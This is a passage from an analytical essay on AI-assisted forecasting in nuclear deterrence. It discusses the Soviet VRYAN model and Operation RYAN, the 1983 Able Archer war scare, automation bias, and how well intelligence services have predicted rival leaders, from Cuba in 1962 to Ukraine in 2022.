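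These two replies are in tension. If rivals disbelieved a British no-first-use pledge as firmly as Britain disbelieves China's, they would still fear a nuclear response to a conventional attack. Britain would therefore lose little deterrence by making the pledge, but it would also gain little, since nobody would be reassured. AI could change this if it let rivals check the pledge against exercises, alert levels and weapons purchases. A sincere pledge would then reassure them more, but they would also be more confident that a conventional attack would not bring nuclear retaliation.

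### Predicting a threshold

A threshold is harder to forecast than a leader's resolve in one important way, because the leader may not have set one. A British prime minister has to write a letter saying what to do if Britain is destroyed, but does not have to decide in advance how to respond if Russia occupies part of Estonia. A French president can leave the limits of vital interests open until a crisis forces a choice. As with Trump, a model of Macron would lose much of its value when his term ends in 2027, since the ministry treats the latest presidential speech as the only authority on doctrine.

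But a challenger can benefit from a less accurate forecast of a threshold. Suppose it is considering three attacks on an ally of France: seizing a border town, seizing a province, or occupying the whole country. It is sure that France would use nuclear weapons at some point, and thinks each of the three is equally likely to be the threshold. Seizing even the town then carries a one-in-three risk of a nuclear response, so the challenger does nothing. Now suppose an AI system predicts that only full occupation would bring a nuclear response, and that when the system is wrong, the other two thresholds are equally likely. If the challenger accepts a risk of up to 4 percent, it will seize the province only if the system is at least 96 percent accurate, but it will seize the town if the system is at least 92 percent accurate.

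A challenger can also learn about a threshold without AI, by taking small steps and seeing what happens. The French ministry calls this getting around deterrence "from below", and wants stronger conventional forces partly to stop it. Forward deterrence may also provide more evidence, because more foreign officers will watch French exercises and satellites can photograph French aircraft at allied bases.

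This evidence is plentiful only for minor provocations. A model could learn from many cases of sabotage, airspace violations and cyberattacks, none of which brought a nuclear response, and become very accurate at predicting reactions to similar acts. Those cases would be a poor guide to the reaction to a much larger attack.

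## The Soviet computer model of an American first strike

The forecasts considered so far would help a challenger predict how a defender might respond to an attack. In the 1970s the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence and security service, built a computer model to warn of a surprise nuclear attack by the United States. Such a forecast affects crisis stability, because a government that expects an attack has a reason to strike first.

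Most of what outsiders know about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The Board read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews with American and British officials, but it never saw the data in the model and qualified much of its account with the word "reportedly". The US government released the report in 2015 with many of the sources blacked out.

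### An index of relative strength

The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. The KGB had reportedly told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance of power with the United States without a computer. It called the model VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack".

VRYAN held about 40,000 items of data, each with its own weight. The data reportedly covered the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the Soviet budget, labor force, natural resources and currency reserves. The software combined the data into a single score for Soviet power as a percentage of American power.

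| Soviet score (United States = 100) | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical: below this, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

Some KGB officials had expected new technology to raise the score gradually, but it fell. The Politburo reportedly received a report based on the model once a month. A partly blacked-out passage in the Board's report states that the Soviet Union would attack first within a few weeks of the score falling below 40, but this claim is hard to judge without its source. The Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model, and could not tell how much the scores influenced its thinking.

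Soviet leaders had reasons to take the scores seriously. Almost all of them had trained as engineers, and the Board suspected they liked a model that put numbers on a confusing situation. Their forces were also vulnerable, with only 15 to 18 percent of their missile submarines normally at sea. American simulations designed to approximate VRYAN suggested that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads its war plans required. Soviet military writers held that whichever side launched a mass nuclear strike first would have an overwhelming advantage, so a false alarm could have been very dangerous.

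### How an assumption became a measurement

The KGB's analysts assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. If that is true, a forecaster can estimate the danger by comparing the two countries' strength, without knowing American intentions. The model's designers then had to decide which kinds of strength mattered and how much, and they reportedly based those choices on the Second World War, which was fought almost entirely without nuclear weapons. Experts chose the scores that separated safety from danger. They could not have checked those thresholds against experience, because no nuclear power had ever launched a first strike on another.

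None of these judgments was visible in the score. A Politburo member who read that the Soviet Union stood at 45 might have thought this measured the danger of attack, when the computer had calculated only relative strength. The analysts had assumed that strength and danger were connected, and the model could not test that assumption. If Soviet currency reserves shrank, for example, the score would fall and the Americans would seem more likely to attack, even if nothing had changed in Washington.

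The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union throughout the 1950s and did not attack. That record was strong reason to doubt the assumption, however low the score fell. Better data or a faster computer would have made the score more precise without correcting this mistake, and might have added to the false confidence described in the worked example.

### What KGB officers had to look for

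The KGB also told its officers abroad to watch for direct signs of an attack, as part of Operation RYAN. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer's *Forecasting Nuclear War* examines translated files on RYAN from the Stasi, the East German security ministry that worked with the KGB. A telegram to the KGB's London office in February 1983 listed twenty tasks, including checking stocks in blood banks and watching the heads of churches and banks. A catalog from 1984 or 1985 contained 292 indicators, including some about the White House parking lot and the treatment of important documents at the US National Archives.

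Some indicators, such as stockpiling oil and slaughtering large numbers of cattle, reflected how the Soviet Union and its allies would themselves have prepared for war. Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer, thinks the approach suited an earlier age, when countries needed time to mobilize. The KGB also had well-placed agents at NATO headquarters, who knew that NATO's crisis procedures were meant to give warning of a Soviet attack. The KGB still decided that NATO could use them to prepare an attack of its own.

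Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, called the operation "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment". Moscow required its officers to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. The reports alarmed Moscow, which then asked for more.

An example with invented numbers shows how badly such orders can mislead. Suppose Moscow thinks there is a 2 percent chance that an attack is coming. Lights burn late at the American defense department 90 percent of the time before a real attack and 10 percent of the time otherwise. If officers report honestly, one report of late lights should raise Moscow's estimate to about 16 percent. A second, independent sign of the same strength should raise it to about 62 percent, above the critical risk of one half in Schelling's burglar game. Now suppose that officers under pressure report each sign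 80 percent of the time even when no attack is coming. The same two reports should then raise the estimate to only about 2.5 percent. If Moscow ignores the effect of its own orders, it will still estimate 62 percent.

American agencies may have added to the alarm. The FBI noted that agencies running double agents had sometimes given those agents material that the Soviets could interpret as a sign of plans for a preemptive attack.

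It is unclear how strong the vicious circle was, because the description comes mainly from Gordievsky. Vadim Bakatin, the last chairman of the KGB, remembered RYAN as regular reports that no country intended to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days. The monthly summaries that survive, from 1986 to 1989, include a report that NATO had "simulated" the move from peace to war in an exercise, so by then the KGB could tell an exercise from a real move to war. No summary from November 1983 has surfaced.

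It is also uncertain whether the officers' reports affected the VRYAN score. The Board treated the collection effort and the computer model as parts of one program. But Fischer found no sign that either the KGB or the Stasi had given the indicators numerical weights, and the files mention software problems that the two services apparently never solved. Gordievsky also described a large computer model of the balance of power, but he said it was in the Ministry of Defense.

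### How close the 1983 war scare came to war

In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which officers practiced procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Relations were already very bad after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in September, and the United States was about to deploy new Pershing II missiles in West Germany. During the exercise, Soviet commanders put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert, one of several measures that Western intelligence had previously seen only in real crises. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots of the US Air Force chose not to respond, and The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* suggests he may have prevented an accidental war.

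The Board concluded that Soviet leaders had genuinely feared an American attack, perhaps under cover of an exercise, and that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" without meaning to. Nate Jones, a nuclear historian at the National Security Archive, takes a similar view. He points out that the exercise involved several things listed in the RYAN catalog. The United States had flown 16,000 troops to Europe under radio silence, and NATO officers put on protective suits and used a new format for nuclear release messages. Jones also cites Gordievsky's recollection that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent its European offices an urgent telegram about a nonexistent alert at American bases. One possible explanation it gave was that the countdown to a first strike had begun.

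*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) uses archives from across the former Soviet bloc to argue that its officials watched the exercise calmly. Miles found that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" at the time and remained a research project for years. Other historians, including Mark Kramer and Vojtech Mastny, also doubt that the exercise nearly led to war.

The Stasi files give Miles some support. A summary dated 7 November 1983, the day the exercise began, covers talks between Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, and his East German counterpart, Markus Wolf. Kryuchkov said that Moscow was still working on how to prevent a surprise attack and had made no central decisions. East Germany did not begin systematic collection until 1985. But the files also show that in August 1984 a senior KGB officer told Wolf about "the problem of not getting deceived" by faulty indicators.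 Jones takes this as a sign that both men feared a false warning could lead Soviet forces to strike first.

The unfinished warning system probably did not cause a panic in 1983, but Soviet leaders could have been frightened without it. Miles quotes Yuri Andropov, then chairman of the KGB, as saying privately in July 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. In January 1983 Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, told allied leaders that it was "difficult to say" where American extortion ended and real preparation for war began.

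There is good evidence that some Soviet leaders were afraid and that some forces went on alert, but none that the leadership was preparing to strike first that November. The historian Bernd Schaefer thinks RYAN may have increased Soviet anxiety and so contributed to Moscow's turn to disarmament under Mikhail Gorbachev. If he is right, an exaggerated forecast of war eventually helped make Soviet leaders more cautious.

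### Synthetic foresight

Modern AI could produce forecasts much more persuasive than a monthly score. In *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink*, James Johnson considers systems that simulate a rival's intentions and show how a crisis might unfold, with maps, images and probabilities. He calls their output "synthetic foresight." The scenarios are meant to make leaders think, but he worries that leaders will treat them as predictions they must act on. He describes three ways this could make a nuclear crisis more dangerous.

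Planners who repeatedly see simulations of an unlikely disaster may come to expect it. If a system often simulates a Chinese nuclear response to American naval movements near Taiwan, officers may start to plan for one, even if it is improbable. Johnson thinks language models are prone to simulating such disasters because scholars have written far more about how crises escalate than about how governments defuse them.

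Software may also interpret an ambiguous action as hostile. When Iran struck an American base in Qatar in 2025 after American attacks on its territory, it took care to avoid casualties. Human analysts understood this as restraint, but Johnson thinks an AI system might have classified the strike simply as aggression. People can make the same mistake without AI, as the KGB did with NATO's crisis procedures.

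The third danger is that forecasts change the behavior they are meant to predict. In a fictional crisis that Johnson sets in 2028, an American system gives an 82 percent chance of Chinese missile strikes on Guam or Okinawa. American forces go on alert. A Chinese system then puts the chance of an American strike at 91 percent, and China mobilizes its missile brigades. The American system treats this as confirmation and raises its estimate to 95 percent.

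The last step repeats Moscow's error in the RYAN example. To go from 82 to 95 percent, the system must assume that China would be about four times as likely to mobilize if it were planning to attack as if it were not. But China might also have mobilized in response to the American alert, without any plan to attack. If it was equally likely to mobilize either way, its mobilization is not evidence of a planned attack, and the estimate should stay at 82 percent. In 1983 Perroots avoided starting such a cycle by not responding to the Soviet alert.

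Johnson bases his argument on theory, earlier research about human judgment, and two fictional crises that he wrote with the help of ChatGPT and other language models. The stories show how a spiral could happen, but they are not evidence that it would, since he decided that the leaders in them would ignore the analysts who urged caution. It is unclear how well any system would perform in a crisis. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key problem for AI in nuclear decisions. RYAN had a related weakness, because its designers assumed that departures from peacetime routine would reveal an attack, although any serious crisis would disrupt routine.

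### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, would make all three dangers worse. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) cites a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. In a monitoring task, they gave some participants an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and gave others no aid. The participants without the aid did better. Those with it missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice when it contradicted both their training and other indicators that were always correct.

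A monitoring task is much simpler than a nuclear crisis, but a machine's mistakes would be harder to catch in a crisis. The participants could have caught the machine's mistakes by checking indicators that were never wrong. A leader trying to judge a rival's intentions has no indicators that reliable.

American Patriot batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though human operators were involved. Horowitz attributes this to misplaced confidence in the system that identified aircraft as friend or foe. In September 1983, by contrast, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction.

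The burglar game shows how much a check like Petrov's can reduce the risk of a mistaken first strike. With a warning system that was 90 percent accurate, the leader in the earlier example had an 8 percent chance of receiving a false warning and striking first. If an officer reviews each warning and catches nine out of ten false ones without rejecting any true ones, the risk falls to 0.8 percent. If the officer accepts the machine's output without checking it half the time, the benefit of human review is halved and the risk rises to 4.4 percent.

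Knowledge of AI seems to affect how much people trust it, though knowing more does not always help at first. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found in a 2024 study that people with little knowledge and experience of AI tended to be overconfident in it, and that greater knowledge could reduce this bias. Johnson cites research in which people who had barely used AI distrusted it, while those with moderate familiarity often relied on it too much. A leader who has seen a few impressive demonstrations may therefore be more likely to rely too much on AI than one who has seen none. Johnson (2026), in *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making*, adds that flexible leaders who think in probabilities will handle the same machine advice differently from leaders committed to a doctrine.

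Horowitz expects automation bias to be most dangerous early on, when people think a technology works better than it does. After some failures they may trust it too little, and a military might then reject software that could have exposed a false alarm. Trust matches performance only after people gain experience with the technology. Militaries have strong reasons to test their systems and keep control of their nuclear weapons, so he does not assume that they will rush to rely on AI. But governments have no experience with AI forecasts in a nuclear crisis, where learning from failures would be extremely dangerous.

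### Understanding a rival's fear

International relations scholars Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes think AI could instead help leaders avoid misunderstandings. They summarize their case in a policy brief in Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*. They want leaders to exercise "security dilemma sensibility", which means considering that a rival may be acting out of fear and that one's own actions may have helped cause it. AI might support this by finding patterns in historical and current data that human analysts would miss.

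The 1983 case suggests a practical use for software that compares records of American and Soviet military activity. Many American officials told the Board that they could not match secret American activity with the Soviet activity that might have been a response to it. Commanders had a good deal of freedom in running exercises, and some ran them aggressively. Comparing the two records might have revealed that some of the alarming Soviet behavior followed American exercises. But the American military would have had to share its secrets with the analysts, and better software would not solve that organizational problem.

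Wheeler and Holmes base their argument on thought experiments about the Cuban missile crisis and Able Archer, so it has no more experimental support than Johnson's. They also warn that leaders who rely too heavily on AI may neglect the personal contact that builds trust. Johnson replies that in a very uncertain crisis, vivid simulations of escalation may reduce the options leaders see. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* is closer to Wheeler and Holmes's view, and predicts that AI will matter most by helping people think differently about escalation and bargaining.

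Which effect is more likely probably depends on what the leaders ask for. VRYAN gave Soviet leaders one number based on one theory of American behavior. The Board recommended that intelligence analysts describe several possible explanations and estimate how likely each is to be true and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. In 1984 American analysts described Soviet talk of war as propaganda. If they had thought propaganda 80 percent likely and genuine fear 20 percent likely, they might still have advised more cautious exercises, because wrongly dismissing the fear could have helped start a nuclear war. An AI system could present its forecasts in this form, but a leader in a hurry might still look only at the most likely explanation.

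### Doubts about surviving a first strike

Horowitz argues that states less sure of their second-strike capability are more likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways. A government confident that it could retaliate can wait for better information, and has little reason to hand early warning to software it does not fully trust. A government that expects to lose its weapons or its leaders within minutes may accept a less reliable system because it is fast. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be tempted to do this. He thinks Russia's conventional military weakness, and the greater reliance on nuclear weapons that comes with it, may explain its interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers.

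The Soviet Union in the early 1980s fits Horowitz's argument fairly well. The Board estimated that Soviet leaders might have had no more than ten minutes to decide how to respond to a surprise attack. The Soviets calculated that Pershing II missiles would cut Moscow's warning time to about eight minutes, although the missiles lacked the range to reach Moscow from West Germany. The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, a system that, by most accounts, would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. Neither VRYAN nor Perimeter used modern AI, however, and Horowitz acknowledges that there is still too little evidence to test his argument.

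AI could also tempt governments to rely on warning software by making them doubt that their weapons would survive an attack, since drones and sensors linked by AI might track mobile missile launchers and submarines. Horowitz doubts that such tracking will soon be good enough for a disarming strike, because launchers would move before missiles reached them and underwater search vehicles have limited power and communications. But a government might rush to adopt risky warning software merely because it believed its forces were exposed, and it could misjudge the threat, as Soviet leaders did when they overestimated the range of the Pershing II. Ellsberg's proposal to put missiles on submarines would therefore also give governments less reason to depend on a fast and unproven forecast.

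## How well intelligence services have predicted rival leaders

How much AI could improve a government's predictions of its rivals depends partly on how well its intelligence services already predict them. In September 1962, American analysts judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. The KGB later made the opposite mistake in Operation RYAN, when it searched for signs of an American attack that nobody was planning.

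### Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962

In the summer of 1962 Soviet ships were bringing more and more weapons to Cuba. On 19 September American intelligence agencies concluded in a joint forecast for policymakers that the weapons were mainly meant to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack (SNIE 85-3-62, in the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba*, 1962). They saw that medium-range missiles in Cuba would give Moscow a considerable military advantage, but thought a submarine base was more likely. They considered either one "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". They also thought Soviet leaders knew that an offensive base might provoke the invasion Moscow was trying to prevent. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed missile sites in Cuba.

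Sherman Kent, who led the CIA board responsible for the estimate, wrote in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) that the analysts had almost no direct evidence. The CIA's inspector general later found eight reports from observers in Cuba that might have described the missiles, among more than a thousand on other matters. Kent thought two or three of the eight should have made the analysts stop and think, but none of those arrived before 19 September. Aerial photographs had also disproved many earlier reports from the ground. A November post-mortem by the CIA (1962) found one earlier clue, a personal message, intercepted in April, to a Russian in Cuba who had been at a Soviet missile test range.

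The analysts therefore relied on general reasoning. They thought that Soviet leaders, who had been careful in earlier crises, must have noticed how angry Americans were about a Communist Cuba. Kent maintained that they had judged the American mood correctly, since Kennedy did react strongly and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had to back down. Their mistake was to assume that Khrushchev would foresee that reaction. Forecasters also have to predict a leader's errors, and the analysts missed Khrushchev's decision, Kent wrote, because "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

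Smith (2007) was less forgiving of the analysts in *The Perils of Analysis*, a later article in the CIA's journal. They seem never to have tested their assumption that Moscow understood American anger. They also did not see that missiles might serve Khrushchev's aim of protecting Cuba, which they had correctly identified. Khrushchev thought the United States would not dare to attack once the missiles were operational.

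Khrushchev's motives for placing missiles in Cuba are still disputed. Kent suspected that Khrushchev thought American resolve had weakened after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion and the building of the Berlin Wall. Smith cites the historian John Lewis Gaddis for nearly the opposite view, that Khrushchev found the United States aggressive and feared losing Cuba. Kennedy's public warning in September came too late to influence the original decision, which the CIA's post-mortem dated to the spring at the latest.

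Kent said that similar reasoning had given the right answer in hundreds of other cases. It works when a leader is well informed, listens to advisers and follows his country's usual policy. But if a leader acts cautiously in 95 crises out of 100, a forecaster who always predicts caution will be right 95 percent of the time and miss every reckless decision. The worked example assumed that forecasts were equally accurate for resolved defenders and bluffers. If accuracy differs between the two, a system can have an excellent overall record and still be useless for telling them apart. An AI model trained on a leader's past decisions could easily have this weakness.

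One senior official did raise the right possibility. *Memorandum prepared by McCone, October 31* records that McCone, then director of the CIA, told colleagues on 10 August that the shipments might include medium-range missiles. He also suggested they might be electronic equipment for use against the launch site at Cape Canaveral, so missiles were only one of his guesses at that stage.

Critics told Kent that his analysts should have tried to think like the Soviet leadership, which he found insulting because they did this every day. He described an intelligence service that had set up an imitation Kremlin staff that included former Communists. The staff soon produced "impeccable Marxist solutions" that, in Kent's view, Khrushchev would have ignored. They knew how Communists reasoned but not how the few men in charge would decide. Software that imitates a foreign leader could have the same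 problem if it learns mostly from people who resemble him.

### The invasion of Ukraine, 2022

American and British intelligence did much better before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. By October 2021, American officials had evidence that President Vladimir Putin was planning a major attack. The troops on Ukraine's border were easy to see, but The Intercept (2022) reported that Putin's intentions were much harder to determine. Former intelligence officials doubted that the United States could read Putin's own communications, but thought it had probably intercepted messages among the growing number of people who had to carry out his orders. An invasion this large was hard to prepare in secret, even if Putin told very few people what he had decided.

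Before Russia invaded Ukraine, units that had taken part in a large exercise in 2021 stayed in Belarus afterward, along with their ammunition. Russia later moved medical supplies, including blood, toward the border. The blood was stronger evidence of an invasion than the tanks were, because a government that is bluffing wants its rival to see tanks but has less reason to move blood.

American officials also distinguished between preparing to invade and deciding to invade. In December the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that Putin had not yet decided. Less than a week before the invasion, President Biden said he was "convinced" that an attack would come within days. Officials had more trouble predicting the date. They had thought an attack likely on 20 January, and Biden had told allies that it could come on 16 February.

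French military intelligence had also followed the buildup, but it expected Russia to choose another option. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said afterward that his services thought conquering Ukraine would have "a monstrous cost". Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, reportedly told the CIA's director that there would be no invasion. Kahl was in Ukraine when it began. An intelligence adviser close to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, thought until the last moment that Putin was bluffing. Zelensky worried that talk of war would cause panic and damage the economy. Ukrainian commanders expected the main attack in the eastern Donbas region and thought the troops north of Kyiv were a diversion.

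The French made much the same mistake as Kent's analysts. They were right that an invasion would bring Russia heavy losses, which American officials privately estimated at 300,000 casualties by August 2023, but wrong to think that this prospect would stop Putin. Their doubts were reasonable at the time, because in April 2021 Russia had assembled its largest force on the border since 2014 and then had not invaded. The Americans and British seem to have predicted the 2022 invasion because they had detailed evidence of Russian plans, which most of their allies did not fully believe.

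### What the warning did not change

Britain and the United States also published much of what they knew, including maps of the expected invasion, details of Russian forces and possible dates (Euronews 2022). The warnings helped allies agree on a response and gave the two governments time to send Ukraine weapons. Early and Gartzke thought that satellites prevent wars partly because would-be attackers know they are being watched, but in 2022 Russia knew it was being watched and still invaded.

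RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* questioned how effective the disclosures had been and noted the danger of crying wolf. Publishing an attacker's plan takes away some of his surprise, but it does not necessarily change how he expects the attack to go, and Putin expected an easy victory. Russian intelligence had studied public opinion in Ukraine and found discontent with the government, which Putin seems to have taken as a sign that Ukrainians would not fight for it. His forces brought supplies for about four days, and some soldiers packed dress uniforms for a parade.

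Putin's advisers had reason to tell him what he wanted to hear. Shortly before the invasion of Ukraine, he humiliated the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service on television, and in April 2022 he reportedly dismissed more than 150 intelligence officers over overly optimistic reports. Alex Younger, a former head of Britain's MI6, called Putin "isolated, badly advised". A forecasting system trained on those officers' reports would have been too optimistic as well.

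Putin also expected a weak response from the West, and he had better grounds for that expectation. European governments had reacted mildly when Russia invaded Georgia in 2008 and seized Crimea in 2014, so a model trained on those cases would probably have predicted the same. Western leaders themselves may not have known in February 2022 how much they would do, especially if Ukraine held out longer than they expected.

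American intelligence analysts had not expected Ukraine to hold out for long and thought Kyiv could easily fall. American officials reportedly offered to evacuate Zelensky. General Scott Berrier, who led the Defense Intelligence Agency, had doubted Ukraine's will to fight and later called this "a bad assessment". The services that correctly predicted the attack had misjudged the defender's resolve, which is what a challenger most needs to know. If Putin had received a good forecast of Ukrainian resistance and believed it, he might not have invaded, just as challengers in the worked example sometimes hold back when a forecast corrects their mistaken confidence.

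### What larger samples show

Researchers have tried to measure forecasting skill over many more cases than Cuba and Ukraine. They usually begin with calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If an analyst gives each of 50 events an 80 percent chance and 40 of them happen, those forecasts are well calibrated. If only 30 happen, the analyst is overconfident. A useful forecaster also gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't, which calibration doesn't measure. Someone who knows that 30 percent of disputes turn violent could give every dispute a 30 percent chance and be perfectly calibrated without identifying the dangerous ones.

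The Brier score measures both qualities at once. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent gives a score of 0.25.

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts in internal drafts, and two outside experts checked what had happened. In 94 percent of cases, the analysts had given a probability above 50 percent to an event that happened or below 50 percent to one that did not. Their average Brier score was 0.074, far better than guessing.

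The forecasts were also too cautious. When Mandel and Barnes made them more extreme, for example by turning 75 percent into 90 percent, the typical gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Their follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), started with a larger set of 3,622 forecasts. They could score 2,013 of these, which used words such as "likely" instead of numbers, and again found very good calibration with too little confidence.

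These results are less reassuring for deterrence than they look. The first study excluded forecasts of the form "if X happens, then Y is likely", which made up 15 percent of the judgments in the reports. A challenger needs that kind of forecast to judge what the defender will do if attacked. Many of the scored questions may also have been easy. One analyst judged it "very unlikely" that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Most countries do not start a war in any given six months, so anyone could score well on such questions by nearly always predicting no war.

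*Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) made a similar objection. Almost all of the Canadian forecasts concerned events less than a year away, and more than half had near-perfect scores. The experts who rated the questions' difficulty already knew the answers. The paper also pointed out that a Brier score gives equal weight to mistakes of the same size, whatever their consequences. An analyst whose only mistake was failing to foresee a third world war would have an excellent score.

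Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found a very different pattern among 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who were attending military colleges and similar programs. They made more than 60,000 judgments, mostly about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. When participants gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true only 57 percent of the time. When they were certain, they were still wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and most of them would have done better by answering 50 percent to every question.

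Officials also tended to overestimate the chance that a statement they were given was true. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that the Islamic State had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and asked others for the chance of the reverse. The two answers should add up to 100 percent, but across 280 such pairs they averaged 110 percent. A leader who asks only "Will they back down?" may therefore get a higher estimate of the chance that a rival will back down than one who also asks "Will they fight?"

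Two minutes of reading about earlier participants' overconfidence improved officials' average score from 0.291 to 0.274 (lower is better). That is a large effect for so little effort, but the trained officials still scored worse than someone who always answered 50 percent. Nobody knows how long the improvement lasts, because each official took only one survey.

The Canadian analysts had time, knew their regions well and had to defend each forecast to a manager, while Friedman's officials gave quick answers to a survey on many subjects. Friedman presents his results as a measure of intuition rather than finished intelligence, but notes that leaders often rely on intuition in a crisis. Senior officials in the George W. Bush administration, for example, gave little systematic thought to the long-term risks of invading Iraq. A leader may therefore be much too sure of what a carefully hedged forecast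 means, whether it comes from an analyst or an AI system.

### A bargaining model at the CIA

Some forecasters have tried to replace intuition with a formal model. Since the early 1980s the CIA has used versions of a computer model by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, known as Policon and Factions, to predict political decisions. Specialists list the people and groups with a say in a decision and estimate what each wants, how much influence each has and how much each cares. The software then calculates the likely outcome of their bargaining. Bueno de Mesquita's *Applications of Game Theory in Support of Intelligence Analysis* (2011) explains the general principle that players choose their actions by anticipating how others will respond.

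In a simplified example with invented numbers, a government is deciding how strongly to respond to an attack, on a scale from 0 (do nothing) to 100 (all-out war). Each participant's weight is their influence multiplied by how much they care.

| Participant | Preferred response | Influence | How much it cares | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | 20 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Party leaders | 50 | 40 | 50% | 20 |
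| Generals | 80 | 60 | 90% | 54 |

The forecast is 50, the position in the middle of the total weight. If the president cares as much as the generals do, his weight rises to 90 and the forecast drops to 20. The result therefore depends on a specialist's estimate of how much the president cares. A defender's resolve is just as hard to estimate, so the model organizes expert judgment more than it replaces it.

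Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst, told the Hoover Institution that the agency had tested Bueno de Mesquita's model on scores of issues before the outcomes were known, and that it was right 90 percent of the time. Science News' *Mathematical Fortune-Telling* reports that Feder had used the model well over a thousand times. It also reports that in 1984 the model predicted that Ali Khamenei and Hashemi Rafsanjani would succeed Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini. Most experts thought this very unlikely, but it happened five years later. The introduction to Bueno de Mesquita's talk in the Carnegie Council's *The Predictioneers Game* also lists the Tiananmen Square massacre and the Persian Gulf War among the model's successes.

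A list of successes is weak evidence without a list of failures. The 90 percent figure is also hard to interpret because it depends on how difficult the questions were and how close a forecast had to be to count as right. A prediction that a government will "make some concessions" is much more likely to come true than one that names the concession. If the CIA's own analysts would have been right nearly as often on the same questions, the model added little. The success rate also comes from the model's inventor and one of its most frequent users.

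Bueno de Mesquita published a more open test in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (2011), which compared a newer version of his model with several rival models on European Union decisions. The newer version did better in most tests. EU decisions come from regular negotiations among governments whose positions are fairly well known, whereas Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba was secret and depended on his beliefs about Kennedy.

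Bueno de Mesquita also gave an example in which better information makes violence more likely, as it does in the worked example. An armed group that would have tried to negotiate with an unpredictable government attacks once it learns that the government will probably refuse to talk.

### Why the record is hard to score

Outsiders mostly know about forecasts that failed badly or that governments chose to publish. Kent's office produced 50 to 80 national estimates a year, and few people remember the ones that were right. Klaus Knorr complained in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* in 1964 that secrecy kept scholars from studying the subject properly, and secrecy still does. In *Computer Simulations in World Politics*, McKelvey asked the CIA for software, manuals and studies from its work with Policon and Factions, and the public page for his request lists it as awaiting a response.

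Even researchers with access to intelligence files may find no probabilities to score. In one American study, analysts read intelligence reports and estimated the probabilities their wording implied, so that researchers could compare the reports with a prediction market. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* notes that these estimates closely followed the analysts' own opinions. The comparison may therefore have measured the analysts' judgment as much as the accuracy of the reports.

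A warning can also prevent the event it predicts. Skinner's *Qualitative Analysis for the Intelligence Community* describes how India's new prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, approved nuclear tests in May 1996. American intelligence noticed the preparations, and the Clinton administration pressed India to stop. No test took place, but Vajpayee lost a parliamentary vote on 28 May and left office, so it is unclear whether the American pressure made any difference. He returned to power in 1998 after again promising to test, and this time India's tests surprised Washington. An official inquiry found that American analysts had assumed Indian politicians would treat campaign promises as loosely as Western politicians do.

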